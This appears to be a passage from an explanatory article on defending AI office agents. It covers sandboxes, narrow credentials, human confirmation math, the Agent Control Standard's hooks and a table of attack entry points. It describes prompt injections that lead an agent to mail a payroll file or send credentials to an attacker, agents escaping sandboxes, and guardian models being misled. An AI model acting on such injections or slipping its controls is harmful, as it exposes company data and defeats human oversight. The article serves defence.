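SC Media's article says that most agent software includes a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, but often leaves it off by default. It adds that agents have escaped from sandboxes, and recommends remote environments, which usually isolate the agent from the user's files better than a sandbox on the user's own computer. Even a perfect sandbox can't prevent misuse of a tool the agent needs. For example, an assistant with permission to read the payroll file and send mail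 can still send the file to a stranger.

Credentials should be narrow in scope as well as short-lived. A token for one task could let an AI assistant create a single calendar event, and could expire after five minutes. This makes more work for developers, and longer tasks may stop when the token expires.

SC Media's article recommends keeping credentials out of the agent's process. A separate program can hold the password and add it to the agent's requests. But if the agent chooses the destination, an injection can direct the request, including the password, to an attacker's server. In a stricter design, the separate program also fixes the address and form of each request, so the agent chooses only a tool and its parameters.

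A company should be able to revoke all of a compromised agent's credentials at once, even though this also interrupts legitimate work. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop warned that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that can act through other services, according to ExecutiveGov.

Human confirmation can stop an action that the other checks allow, unless approval fatigue leads the employee to approve requests without reading them. If the employee reads a share r of requests carefully and recognises a malicious one with probability d when reading it, the chance of stopping an attack is r × d.

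Suppose an assistant asks an employee to confirm 40 actions a day. If the employee reads 20% of the requests carefully and recognises 80% of the attacks among those, the chance of stopping an attack is 16%. If the company cuts the requests to four a day and the employee then reads 90% of them carefully, the chance rises to 72%. The numbers are invented, but asking for confirmation less often can make an assistant safer in this way. Each request should show the exact recipient, action and attachment, and ordinary code should write it, because a misled model might describe the action falsely.

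### The Agent Control Standard

These checks need a point at which software can stop the agent before it acts. The Agent Control Standard defines such points, called hooks, so security teams can apply one policy to agents from different makers. Its creators, including staff of the security company Zenity, launched it in May 2026. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that it had received the standard as a donation.

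The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement describes hooks that run when an agent receives input, calls a tool, saves a memory, runs code or starts another agent. A separate program, the Guardian Agent, can then allow, deny or modify the action. Pillar Security, which took part in the work, says the Guardian Agent can also ask about an action or defer it. For the office assistant, one hook could check the recipients of an invitation and another the source of a note before the assistant saves it.

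The standard also defines formats for activity records and for a list of an agent's models, tools and other parts. The records would help an investigator reconstruct an attack, and the list would help them find every agent with a compromised plug-in.

The Agent Control Standard gives companies a uniform way to enforce their policies, but it doesn't decide which actions are safe, so it can't make up for a weak policy. If the Guardian Agent relies on a language model, malicious text may mislead it too. The standard is also at an early stage. According to a copy of its repository, version 0.1 is a public preview, and support for denying and modifying actions within MCP and A2A is planned for version 3. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is a separate project that also defines where and how agent software enforces policies.

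### A smaller attack surface for the office assistant

The company could redesign its assistant to use CaMeL's separation for tasks that involve outside text and to ask for confirmation before anything leaves the company. The redesign would also make the following changes at the eight entry points.

| Entry point | Change | Attacks that remain | Usefulness lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None, because the model's developer controls it | Backdoors and planted opinions | None |
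| Model files, packages and servers | Use safetensors, freeze packages and run them in a sandbox | Malicious code in an approved version | New features and security fixes arrive later |
| Queries | Require staff logins, limit spending and keep secrets out of the system prompt | Employees extracting the system prompt | Some long tasks stop early |
| Text the model reads | Separate planning from reading | False facts and misleading summaries | Tasks whose steps are in an email |
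| Plug-ins and tool descriptions | Replace the calendar plug-in with the company's own code | Flaws in that code | The plug-in's extra features |
| Tool execution and permissions | Remove deletion and use one narrow token per task | Harmful actions within the token's limits | Employees delete files themselves |
| Output | Block outside images and display links as plain text | Employees copying a malicious link | Sources no longer open with a click |
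| Memory, retrieval and other agents | Save only notes that employees approve and disconnect outside agents | False documents in shared folders | Automatic scheduling with suppliers' agents |

Only the third-party plug-in and the connection to outside agents disappear. The company has narrowed most of the other entry points but still depends on the developer for the training data.

When the employee asks for a call with the supplier, the planning model writes its program before the assistant opens any mail. The reading model finds a time, and the employee confirms the address and the time before the invitation goes out. An injected request to attach the payroll file to the invitation fails, because the plan doesn't include that file and the token for this task doesn't grant access to it. But if an attacker has taken over the supplier's real mailbox, the address looks right and the employee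 will probably approve a meeting with the attacker.

If the company's tasks resembled the AgentDojo tests and it used GPT-5.5, employees would have to do about 13 more of every 100 tasks themselves. Policy checks could increase that number considerably. The company could reserve the full design for tasks that involve payments or personnel files and use a simpler assistant, without access to either, for the rest.

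A false bank account number in a supplier's email remains dangerous because the attack works without a tool call. The assistant can report the number accurately, and an employee can then pay the attacker. To prevent this, the accounting department has to confirm any new account number by calling the supplier on a phone number it already had.
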